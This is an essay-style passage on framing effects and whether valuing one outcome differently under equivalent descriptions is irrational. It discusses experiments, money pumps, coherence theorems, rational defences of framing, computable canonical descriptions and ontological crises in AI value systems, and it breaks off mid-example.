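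Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, ran three experiments to test whether researchers need to hide the connection between the two versions of a problem. Framing effects appeared without any delay or unrelated tasks between the versions, and adding them brought no convincing benefit. Aczel and colleagues suspect that many people don't correct themselves, even when the versions are so close together, because the two are not really identical. In that case, answering them differently would not be inconsistent.

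### Do people think the two versions should be treated alike?

Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, tested that suspicion by asking the participants. She gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems on a computer, with the two members of a pair never next to each other. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. When people respond differently to two versions, she calls it a true framing effect if they agree that they should treat them alike, and a pseudo framing effect if they defend the difference.

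In the disease problem, the students rated their choice from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the risky one). The average rose from 4.4 when the text mentioned lives saved to 6.4 when it mentioned deaths. 65% of the students gave different answers to the two versions, but only 10% thought the versions should be treated differently. So at least 55%, or about 17 students, answered differently without thinking the difference was justified.

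A pair about joining a tennis club had the opposite result. The students estimated how often they would play in the next six months despite a painful elbow. On average they said about 10 times if they had paid $300 to join the club, and about 6 times if they had not. Most of the students thought the payment should make a difference, although economists usually hold that money already spent should not. These students regarded the two cases as different situations, so their different answers weren't inconsistent by their own standards.

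Frisch's results for the disease problem are hard to reconcile with the idea that people see two different situations. Of these experiments, hers is also the closest to the councillor's case, because the same people valued both descriptions and then compared them side by side. But 31 students are a small sample, and some people will move a point or two on a ten-point scale at random. In a pair of questions about petrol, 23% answered differently depending on whether a garage gave a discount for cash or charged extra for credit, though the average barely moved and nobody thought the two prices should be treated differently. Some of the 65% whose answers changed in the disease problem probably changed them at random too.

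LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures for consistency in the disease problem are similar to those in a later study by Frisch (1993) and one by Stanovich and West (1998), so Frisch's first group is unlikely to have been unusual. But Frisch asks which of the two answers is right, and her students' agreement that the versions are equivalent doesn't settle that.

### Does more thought remove the effect?

If framing effects came only from careless reading, people who thought harder should show smaller ones. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this with 365 students, each of whom saw one version of a problem. They used seven problems, including the disease problem, Arrow's cancer treatments and Schelling's question about taxes. Half of the students had to explain their choices. All of them completed a questionnaire measuring need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

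All seven problems produced a framing effect, and neither explaining a choice nor enjoying thought reduced it. Of the 28 interactions tested among wording, explaining a choice and enjoying thought, only one was statistically significant. It occurred in the cancer problem, where the wording affected only the students who had to explain themselves.

The effect was especially large for the tax problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored an answer as 1 if the student wanted a larger allowance per child for the poor than for the rich, 0 if she wanted equal allowances, and −1 if she wanted a smaller one for the poor. The average was 0.45 when the question described a benefit for having more children, and −0.90 when it described a surcharge for having fewer. These results support Schelling's classroom story much more strongly than the mixed results from the surveys of German employees and Belgian politicians,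 though all the students attended one selective university.

A few earlier experiments had found that thinking about a problem can reduce framing effects. Sieck and Yates (1997) had people consider a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and some framing effects became smaller, but the sure option in the disease problem was still 18 percentage points more popular when the text described gains than when it described losses. LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite studies in which experts, and people with money at stake, were as susceptible to framing as everyone else.

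Thinking did help when people saw both versions of a problem. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment with 292 students, 79% of those who enjoyed effortful thinking made the same choice in both versions of the disease problem, compared with 65% of the others. In the earlier research reviewed in *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, greater cognitive capacity went with a smaller framing effect only when participants had seen both versions.

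But the wording affected the more thoughtful students' first answers as much as everyone else's. They were more consistent because their second answer was more likely to match their first. Suppose the councillor hears r1 first and values plan W at 10. An hour later she hears r2, remembers her answer and says 10 again. If she had heard r2 first, she would have said 4 both times. She no longer contradicts herself, but the value she gives depends on which description she heard first.

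### Language models as subjects

Language models are convenient subjects for such experiments because an experimenter can ask for a second valuation without leaving any memory of the first, and can repeat each question many times to separate the effect of a description from noise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a short text, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option was counted as indifferent.

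Mazeika and colleagues also repeated the comparisons in other languages and with reworded questions, and the fitted utilities remained highly correlated. This suggests that the utilities did not depend on one prompt alone. But highly correlated utilities can still contradict each other about particular outcomes. If a new wording lowered the utility of plan W from 10 to 4 and left the utilities of 499 other outcomes unchanged, the correlation would stay close to 1, even though the model would now prefer plan X to plan W.

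Changing the question is also a weaker test than redescribing the outcome. A proper repeat of the disease problem would fit one utility to the sure programme described by how many people survive, fit another to the same programme described by how many die, and compare the two. A difference would still need interpretation, because the model might have failed to connect the two descriptions to the same programme, or might have treated the wording as a clue about what the user wanted.

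### The distance from a perfect reasoner

No participant in these experiments had full information or unlimited computation. The disease problem comes fairly close to removing the limit on computation, since one subtraction shows that its two descriptions are equivalent, and participants are told to treat the estimates as exact. But it leaves out who the 600 people are, what the programmes cost and what happens afterwards, and although an experimenter could supply more facts, they could never supply all of them. People may fill in the missing details differently when they think about deaths than when they think about survivors.

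People also have limited attention. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare someone who knows both frames to someone looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that appears to face one way and then the other. She knows about both views but can't see them at once. If framing effects persist for this reason, they may not occur in a reasoner with unlimited computation. If framing effects instead disappear when people see both versions, that result would be just as hard to extend to such a reasoner, because people may repeat an answer only to avoid looking foolish.

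An experiment could get closer by randomizing which description each person reads first, then showing both together. Only people who could explain why the descriptions were equivalent would go on to give a final valuation, which they could revise on another day. If the final valuations no longer depended on which description came first, reflection would have removed the effect of order, at least for those people and that problem. If they still did, ignorance of the equivalence could not explain the difference, and the experimenters would have to find out whether the participants had two settled values or none.

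## Is it irrational, and what does it cost?

The usual argument that inconsistent values are irrational is that someone could exploit an agent who holds them. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent where it started but with less money. The councillor's two values for plan W make a money pump possible.

Suppose the council has adopted W, a developer will change the plan for a fee, and each pound the councillor pays counts as a loss of 1 to her.

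| What the developer talks about | Her value for W | Her value for X | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old streets | 4 | 6 | pays £1 to swap W for X |
| the 500 families | 10 | 6 | pays £1 to swap X for W |

She is back at plan W and has lost £2. The developer can now mention the old streets again and collect another £2.

The fees could be higher. She would pay almost £2 for the first swap and almost £4 for the second, so one round can cost her up to

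(v(X) − v(r2)) + (v(r1) − v(X)) = v(r1) − v(r2).

The value of X cancels out, so the most she can lose in one round is 6, the gap between her two values for W.

She ends up with W and £2 less, which is worse under either description: it is worth 8 instead of 10 under r1, and 2 instead of 4 under r2. She might protest that she came out ahead, because she valued the swaps at 2 and 4 and paid only £1 for each. But she is counting the change from r2 to r1 as a gain, and nothing in the district has changed. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none, so keeping W from the start dominates making both swaps.

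The pump works only if her description changes between the swaps. If she kept thinking about the old streets, she would pay for X and stay there. Few people meet a developer like this one, but a seller can profit more simply, by describing a product the way buyers value most. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when they read that it gives full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with the same symptoms than when they read that it works in half of all cases. A company could charge more for the same protection by mentioning the strains.

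### Two choices that make a bad pair

People can also lose money without anybody exploiting them. In the same 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to read two decisions and then make both.

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| 1 | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| 2 | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| 2 | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

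The most popular pair was A and D, which 73% of the students chose. Only 3% chose B and C. Adding up each pair gives:

- A and D: 25% chance of winning $240, 75% chance of losing $760
- B and C: 25% chance of winning $250, 75% chance of losing $750

Choosing B and C gives the player the same chances of winning and losing as choosing A and D, but leaves her $10 better off either way. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people the choice in this combined form, all of them chose B and C.

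Applying the square root from the disease problem to dollars reproduces the reversal. A is worth about 15.5 and B about 7.9, while C is worth about −27.4 and D about −23.7, so a person who values each decision separately takes A and D. If she adds up the money from both decisions before valuing it, she takes B and C, because that pair is worth about −16.6 and A and D about −16.8.

Another group answered a modified version for real money and chose in a similar way. The mistake is easy to correct, though, because the students had all the numbers in front of them and could have added them to see which pair was better. So the result shows what people lose through valuing by description when they don't combine their decisions. A reasoner with unlimited computation could avoid that loss by combining everything before valuing it, but real people often can't. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that many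 everyday decisions would come out differently if people combined them, and that problems such as choosing a portfolio of investments are too complex to combine without a computer.

### Can the councillor see the trades coming?

The councillor loses money to the developer partly because she considers one swap at a time. If she instead knows about both offers, and knows that the developer will talk about the families before the second one, she can reason backwards. At the second offer she will value W minus £2 at 8 and X minus £1 at 5, so she will swap. If she pays for X now, she will therefore end up back at W with £2 less, which she currently values at 2. She currently values keeping W at 4, so she refuses the first swap and the developer earns nothing.

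She still values W at 10 under r1 and at 4 under r2, so she has no utility function over plans. An agent can therefore escape this pump without having a utility function.

Foresight protects her less well when she is unsure what will happen. Let p be the probability that the developer comes back and talks about the families. While she is thinking of the old streets, the first swap is worth

(1 − p) × 5 + p × 2 = 5 − 3p

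to her, which is more than 4 whenever p is below one third. If p is one quarter, she accepts the swap, and one time in four she ends up with W and £2 less.

Even with perfect foresight, she ends up with a plan that she ranks lower at the time. While she thinks of the old streets, she would rather pay for X and keep it, which is worth 5, than keep W, which is worth 4. So she would pay a lawyer up to £1 for a contract that forbids her to swap back. Later, thinking of the families, she would pay up to £3 to get out of it. With the developer's two fees, she could pay £6 in total, which is the gap between her two values for W. She can avoid the legal payments too if she foresees them, but then she has to do without the contract.

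### Do any theorems require a utility function?

AI safety researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose dominated strategies. If that were true, foresight would only delay the councillor's losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, looked up the theorems they cite and concluded that none supports the claim.

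Savage's theorem doesn't mention losses, and neither does the older theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern or the theorem behind Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

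The remaining arguments are money pumps, which have assumptions of their own. Thornley concentrates on the pump against incomplete preferences. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose she owns the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar.

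But she has no preference in favour of the swaps either, so she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump against incomplete preferences. He also proves that it never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards.

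In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps for all the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Thornley points out that the pumps for the axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

The councillor could adopt the same policy, but it would sometimes make her act against a preference. Once she has swapped W for X, she has turned down W, so the policy requires her to refuse W minus £2. But she is then thinking of the families, and she values W minus £2 at 8 and X minus £1 at 5. Thornley's proof covers people with gaps and doesn't extend to people with two values. His more general point does apply to her, though. No known theorem shows that she must lose money unless she settles on one value for W.

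### The committee and the contract

*Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay by John Wentworth, also describes agents that avoid losses without a utility function. One prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it never swaps either for the other. Wentworth compares it to a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. He argues that with finitely many options, any preferences without a cycle match those of some such committee. His motivating example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but generally has no utility function of its own because wealth moves between traders as they trade.

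In the councillor's case, one imaginary member values plans under r1 and another under r2. The r1 member values W at 10 and X at 6, so she vetoes a swap from W to X. The r2 member values X at 6 and W at 4, so she vetoes a swap from X to W. The councillor therefore keeps whichever plan she has, and the developer can't sell her either swap.

Wentworth's essay also discusses a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. Counting New York as two states, one for each route, makes his preferences consistent. Counting "W under r1" and "W under r2" as two states likewise puts the councillor's preferences in a single order, with X in the middle, but it doesn't protect her from the developer. The traveller can't go directly from one version of New York to the other, whereas the developer can move the councillor from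 "W under r1" to "W under r2" just by talking to her.

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees with vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he argues that these committees do choose dominated strategies, because they miss trades that would benefit every member. In his example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value some of the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
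|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have to swap mushroom for anchovy before they can swap anchovy for pepperoni, John vetoes the first swap and David would veto the second, so they keep mushroom.

They could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. This might be a bad deal for David if anchovy-to-pepperoni offers are more common, so the contract can include a lottery. Suppose they expect 20 offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accept every offer of the first kind and toss a coin to decide whether to accept each of the second, they can expect 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni pizzas and no change in anchovy, so both gain. Wentworth argues that any agent with such gaps in its preferences has a similar reason to commit to a more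 complete ranking, and that this reason disappears only when its preferences fit a utility function.

The councillor's vetoes have the same drawback. Let W+ be plan W with a small park added, so that W+ is worth 11 under r1 and 5 under r2. If the developer first offers to replace W with X, and would then offer to replace X with W+, she refuses the first swap and never gets the park, even though W+ is better than W under both descriptions.

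The essay acknowledges weaknesses in its argument. In its example, the friends ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. If they planned ahead throughout, they could accept anchovy to get pepperoni and would need no contract. Thornley's defenders can therefore say that foresight is enough. Wentworth's side can answer that a real agent seldom knows which offers are coming, so committing to a ranking may be safer. That seems right for ordinary agents, but it depends on uncertainty and would not apply to an agent that knew every future offer. The argument also leaves open which ranking the agent should adopt, which Wentworth treats as a bargaining problem. The councillor would not get her park just by settling on one value for W. If she valued W at 10 or 7 and still considered one swap at a time, she would refuse X. If she valued W at 4 and W+ at 5, she would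 accept X and then keep it. To reach W+ one swap at a time, she needs a ranking that puts X above W and below W+.

### What a listener can learn from a description

Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that it can be rational to value a thing differently under different descriptions. The simplest defence is that a speaker's choice of description carries information. When someone says that a cup is half empty, a listener can ask why the speaker didn't call it half full. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie introduced the term "information equivalence" for cases where the choice between descriptions gives the listener no relevant information. They argue that reacting differently to two descriptions is not a mistake if the descriptions are logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

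Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, report an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side said that black had come up three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would expect.

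A listener can use this to work backwards. Suppose she hasn't seen the die, thinks each kind equally likely, and knows that everyone who doesn't mention black mentions white. If she hears about black, the probability that the die has only one black side is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%.

If she hears about white, it is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. Both sentences report the same six rolls, but she should draw different conclusions from them.

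People seem to make such inferences without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full glass and one empty glass, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and set out "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to set out the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the same reasoning could explain why people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat", because shoppers may infer that ground beef is usually less lean than that. According to *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*, the defence doesn't depend on expected utility theory, because it also works in more general models of choice.

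The evidence is weaker for choices between sure and risky options. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the programmes in the disease problem to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore take the word "saved" as a mild recommendation of the sure programme. But Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary and say they don't know whether such information matters much in problems of this kind.

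The defence also depends on the speaker's motives. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers no longer chose their words in the usual way and listeners no longer drew the usual conclusions. The councillor would be wise not to draw the usual conclusions from the developer's remarks about families, since the developer earns a fee by changing her mind.

This defence fails if the councillor has full information, because she already gives every relevant fact a probability of 1 and no choice of words can change that. She may also have no speaker to learn from, since she can think of r1 and r2 herself. Sher and McKenzie concede that if an experimenter could put knowledge directly into people's heads without saying anything, the argument for treating logically equivalent descriptions alike would succeed.

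### Can Agamemnon be rational?

Bermúdez's defence applies even to someone like Agamemnon, who knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. *Against extensionality* starts from the idea that people base their preferences on reasons, and that some reasons are visible only under one frame. Macbeth can think of killing King Duncan as bravely taking the throne, or as murdering a guest and kinsman he has a duty to protect. To do justice to such a situation, a person should look at it in more than one way, and may form a different preference each time. Bermúdez thinks these preferences are rational because the process that produced them is rational.

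Bermúdez denies that Agamemnon's preferences are circular. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could never choose what she most preferred, because she would always prefer something else. Agamemnon's options can be ranked, with obeying Artemis first and murdering his daughter last. The obvious objection is that he can't do the first without doing the last. Bermúdez replies that people choose only between outcomes seen in some way, never between bare outcomes.

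His most practical example is self-control. Suppose a woman at a party values another drink at 5 and a clear head in the morning at 4, so she is about to have the drink. She then thinks of the clear head as "having successfully resisted", values that at 7, and goes home. There is some evidence that redescribing an option in this way works. Mischel and Baker (1975) offered children a small treat immediately or a larger one if they waited. Children who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" held out for 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for children who thought of them as "yummy and chewy".

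The marshmallow study shows that a helpful description can change what people do, but not that holding two values is rational, since a child who consistently cared less about the immediate treat would have waited just as well. The woman at the party may not have two values for one outcome. Bermúdez suggests that she may value having resisted partly as a sign that she will resist next time. If so, "having successfully resisted" contains a relevant fact that "a clear head in the morning" leaves out, and she has just switched to a fuller description.

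Weisel and Zultan object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over their aspects. Another critic makes a similar objection, reading Agamemnon's preferences as holding only other things being equal. On this reading, he would rather obey a goddess than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than kill his child. Many people could consistently agree with both statements, because neither ranks the whole act of sacrificing Iphigenia against the whole alternative. The same critic adds that if frames are among the things a person chooses between, some framing effects can be rational without violating extensionality.

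This reading would work as a defence of Agamemnon but not of the councillor, whose 10 and 4 are both valuations of the whole plan. To defend her, Bermúdez has to say that it can be rational to hold two conflicting overall verdicts. His argument is least convincing here for a reasoner without limits. He says that in cases like Macbeth's, reasons that count under one frame are almost invisible from the other, but such a reasoner could see all the reasons at once, weigh them and arrive at a single value. If the reasons were too different to weigh against each other, the reasoner would have a preferential gap rather than two values.

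Bermúdez could reply that looking at all the reasons together is just one more frame, with no special authority over the others. He does allow for situations that a person can't resolve by moving to a larger frame. The reply is coherent, but it leaves Agamemnon with no answer about whether to sacrifice Iphigenia or spare her, and he must do one or the other.

### When are two outcomes really different?

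Broome's approach is to ask whether the agent is valuing one outcome or two. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses his example of Maurice, who would choose staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences look circular. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is therefore a different outcome from staying at home instead of climbing, and his ranking becomes:

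home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Some such distinctions are plainly reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but who takes the small apple when choosing between the two apples. She is being polite, since her host will eat whatever she leaves. Taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange.

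If people could draw such distinctions whenever they liked, transitivity would rule out nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. Three options form three pairs. If Maurice labels each option by the alternative it is paired with, he has six labelled options, and each appears in only one pair. Transitivity rules out a set of preferences only when the same option appears in more than one pair. Description invariance has the same problem. If the councillor may count W under r1 and W under r2 as different outcomes merely because she values them differently, no one can ever violate invariance.

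Broome offers two solutions. One is his principle that outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other allows Maurice to draw any distinction he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between the outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, rationality involves more than consistency, because something has to determine which differences justify a preference. Broome concludes that nobody can consistently hold the moderate view, associated with Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another.

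The philosopher James Dreier thought this went too far, and proposed asking Maurice instead. If Maurice could somehow choose between home-instead-of-Rome and mountaineering, and would choose home, then he does care about the distinction, and his preferences are rational. Mamou responds with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she would fail Dreier's test because it uses the wrong outcome. Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about, and that we need a separate theory to judge whether the description is a good one.

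A test like Dreier's still helps with the councillor. While she is thinking of the old streets, a hypnotist offers to make her think of W as homes for 500 families from then on, without changing anything in the district. If W under r1 is a different and better outcome, worth 6 more to her, she should be willing to pay up to £6. In that case her own state of mind is part of what she values, she has been consistent all along, and the developer's two swaps didn't return her to where she started. If she would pay only a few pence for happier thoughts, treating W under each description as a separate outcome can't explain a gap of 6.

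Broome's defence still holds with unlimited information and computation, because it depends on which differences matter, not on what anyone knows. But it works for the councillor only if she would pay the hypnotist, and doing so would mean giving her own peace of mind a strange amount of weight in a decision about other people's homes.

### What is left for a reasoner without limits?

Suppose the councillor would not pay, knows every offer she will ever get, and can foresee what she will think when each one comes. Then no developer can trick her out of any money. If she is still irrational, that must be because violating description invariance is irrational in itself.

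Tversky and Kahneman thought representational inconsistency was irrational. In 1986 they ranked the main principles behind expected utility theory by how hard each is to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned the sure-thing principle and some had abandoned transitivity, but Tversky and Kahneman considered dominance and invariance essential. They based their support for invariance on the intuition that a change of form shouldn't affect the choice if the actual outcomes stay the same. Most people share this intuition, but Bermúdez rejects it for cases like Agamemnon's. Money pumps can't settle that disagreement, because an agent with enough foresight avoids them.

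Her inconsistency would still hurt her in another way. If she votes while thinking of the old streets, she chooses X, knowing that under r1 she would consider this a mistake worth 4. If she votes while thinking of the families, she chooses W, knowing that under r2 she would consider this a mistake worth 2. Anyone who can control which description she has in mind when she votes can control her vote, even though she knows exactly what they are doing.

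## Can one standard description remove the inconsistency?

The most direct remedy is to convert every description of a situation into one standard form, the canonical description, and to value only that. If the councillor converted r1 and r2 into the same third description before valuing plan W, she could not give it two values.

In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) found that reflection often wasn't enough to remove the inconsistency. People who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. Even after rereading both versions, they still wanted the sure programme when the text mentioned lives saved and the risky one when it mentioned lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a canonical description as one of the only two ways they could think of to guarantee invariance.

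The other approach is to count only the expected number of lives or dollars. Both disease programmes save 200 people on average, so they receive the same value however they are worded. Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in this rule for human lives but thought it clearly inadequate for money. Most people prefer a certain $800 to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. The rule also doesn't apply to outcomes without an objective measure, such as the loss of an old neighbourhood.

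### Stating money as total wealth

Business students learn a simple canonical form for money, which is to think about total assets instead of gains and losses. Suppose a woman has £10,000 and may get either of these offers:

- She receives £300, then chooses between another £100 for certain and a coin toss for £200 or nothing.
- She receives £500, then chooses between losing £100 for certain and a coin toss to lose £200 or nothing.

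If she treats the first payment as settled and applies the square root to what follows, she makes opposite choices. If she adds up all her money first, the two offers are the same.

| | Certain option | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| value as a gain (£300 offer) | 10 | about 7.1 |
| value as a loss (£500 offer) | −10 | about −7.1 |
| total wealth (either offer) | £10,400 | £10,300 or £10,500 |
| value of total wealth | 101.9804 | 101.9792 |

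She now takes the certain option both times, but her attitude to risk has changed a great deal. The difference of 0.0012 is worth only about 24p to her. She would also stake £10 on a fair coin for the chance to win £10.01, whereas most students in a sample that Kahneman and Tversky describe refused to stake $10 to win less than $30. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that losing an amount feels worse than gaining the same amount feels good. A description in terms of total wealth doesn't record whether an outcome is a loss, so the canonical form removes the students' dislike of losing even if it is something they value and not a mistake to be corrected.

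Kahneman and Tversky call the advice to use one standard description "easier to give than to follow". People naturally think in gains and losses unless they might be ruined. To follow the advice, they would also have to combine all the decisions they face at the same time, which most students failed to do even with two simple ones. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) say that people do rework their options before valuing them, but to simplify the choice. People still value the reworked options as gains or losses, so this step doesn't guarantee that equivalent descriptions receive the same value.

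A canonical form is harder to find for health or safety. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by deaths from all causes, from disease in general, or from the particular disease. Even for one disease, two officials can each be consistent and still disagree. By the earlier square-root calculation, an official who always counts the victims chooses the risky programme under either wording, while one who always counts the survivors chooses the sure one.

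### When can a canonical description be computed?

To check whether two lists contain the same numbers, one can sort both and compare them. The sorted list is a canonical form. Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, use this example to introduce a general definition. A function c is a canonical form if c(r) is always equivalent to r, and c(r1) = c(r2) whenever r1 and r2 are equivalent. A reasoner with any valuation v can then define a new one:

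v*(r) = v(c(r)).

If r1 and r2 are equivalent, c turns them into the same description, so v* gives them the same value. This is true even if v was neither consistent nor sensible.

Some canonical forms are easy to compute. In decimal notation, 137 × 24 is written as 3,288. For descriptions built from basic facts using "and", "or" and "not", a truth table works. For example, a council's promise of "no flats without a park" has the same truth table as "a park, or no flats".

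| Flats | Park | No flats without a park | A park, or no flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | true | true |

The last two columns match, so the promises are equivalent. A full table needs 2^n rows for n basic facts, which is 1,048,576 rows for 20 facts and more than 10^30 for 100. There may be no general shortcut. Fortnow and Grochow note that this equivalence problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. A truth table also wouldn't connect the survival and death figures in the cancer problem unless somebody had entered the link.

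Sometimes no algorithm can find a standard description for every situation. A description can be a program that computes what will happen, much like the programs that Blume and colleagues' agents choose between. Consider two contracts based on any computer program P. Contract A pays £1 every day, except that it pays nothing on day n if P halts after exactly n steps. Contract B pays £1 every day. The contracts are equivalent if and only if P never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every such pair of contracts, whether they are equivalent.

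Anyone can find out what contract A pays on day n by running P for n steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from slow calculations. *Computable Component-wise Reducibility* (2013) proves that the problem is as hard as any equivalence problem in which a finite search can find any difference that exists, even for programs whose running time grows no faster than the square of the input's length.

A computable canonical form exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. A reasoner who can compute a canonical form can decide equivalence by converting both descriptions and comparing the results. Conversely, if she can decide equivalence, she can go through all possible descriptions from shortest to longest, in alphabetical order within each length, and use the first one equivalent to hers.

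Testing whether two descriptions are equivalent can be quick even when converting them to one standard description, called a canonical form, is slow. For example, we can call two numbers equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by 15. By this test, 2 and 7 are equivalent because 4 and 49 both leave a remainder of 4. If a canonical form turns 7 into 2, the difference between them is 5, which is a factor of 15. Fortnow and Grochow use this method to show that if every equivalence that is quick to test had a canonical form that is quick to compute, there would be a fast way to factor large numbers, which nobody has found for ordinary computers.

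### Two meanings of "unlimited computation"

Unlimited computation might mean as much time and memory as any finite task requires. A reasoner with these resources could fill in a truth table with 10^30 rows, but she could not recognise every pair of equivalent contracts. She would eventually find a day on which two different contracts pay different amounts, but if the contracts are equivalent, she may go on checking forever.

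Alternatively, she might have an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. She could ask it whether a search for a difference between the contracts would ever end, and its answer would settle whether they are equivalent. Comparing programs that may run forever without giving an answer requires a stronger oracle, and no oracle can answer every such question about machines that use it. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, so anyone making a claim about a reasoner with unlimited computation should specify which kind they mean.

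The councillor needs neither, because she already knows that r1 and r2 describe the same plan. She could adopt the rule of using the shortest equivalent description. If only the two labels were available, "homes for 500 families" is shorter than "the end of an old neighbourhood", so she would value W at 10 and vote for it. In French, though, "la fin d'un vieux quartier" is shorter than "des logements pour 500 familles", so a councillor who applied the rule in French would value W at 4 and vote for X. Both councillors would be consistent, but their votes would depend on the length of the phrases in their language.

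### Moving a goal to a new world model

A complete physical description of the district, down to the position of every particle, would be a less arbitrary choice because it favours neither the families nor the streets. But the councillor's values concern people, homes and harm, none of which appear in a list of particle positions, so she may have no value to assign to that description.

The same problem arises when an agent replaces its world model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

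His solution covers models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent acts, the state changes with known probabilities, and each state produces some observation. The utility function U assigns a number to each state in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from each new state to the old states it most resembles. The map can be uncertain, so φ(o | n) is the probability it gives to old state o when the new state is n. The new state then gets the utility

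U_new(n) = the sum of φ(o | n) × U(o) over all old states o.

De Blanc wants the map to depend on how the models behave, not on the names of their states. If the two models have the same structure, the map should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

To find such a map, he adds a second map from old states to new ones. One can then translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. Each mismatch adds a penalty, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the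 smallest total penalty.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten searches was this:

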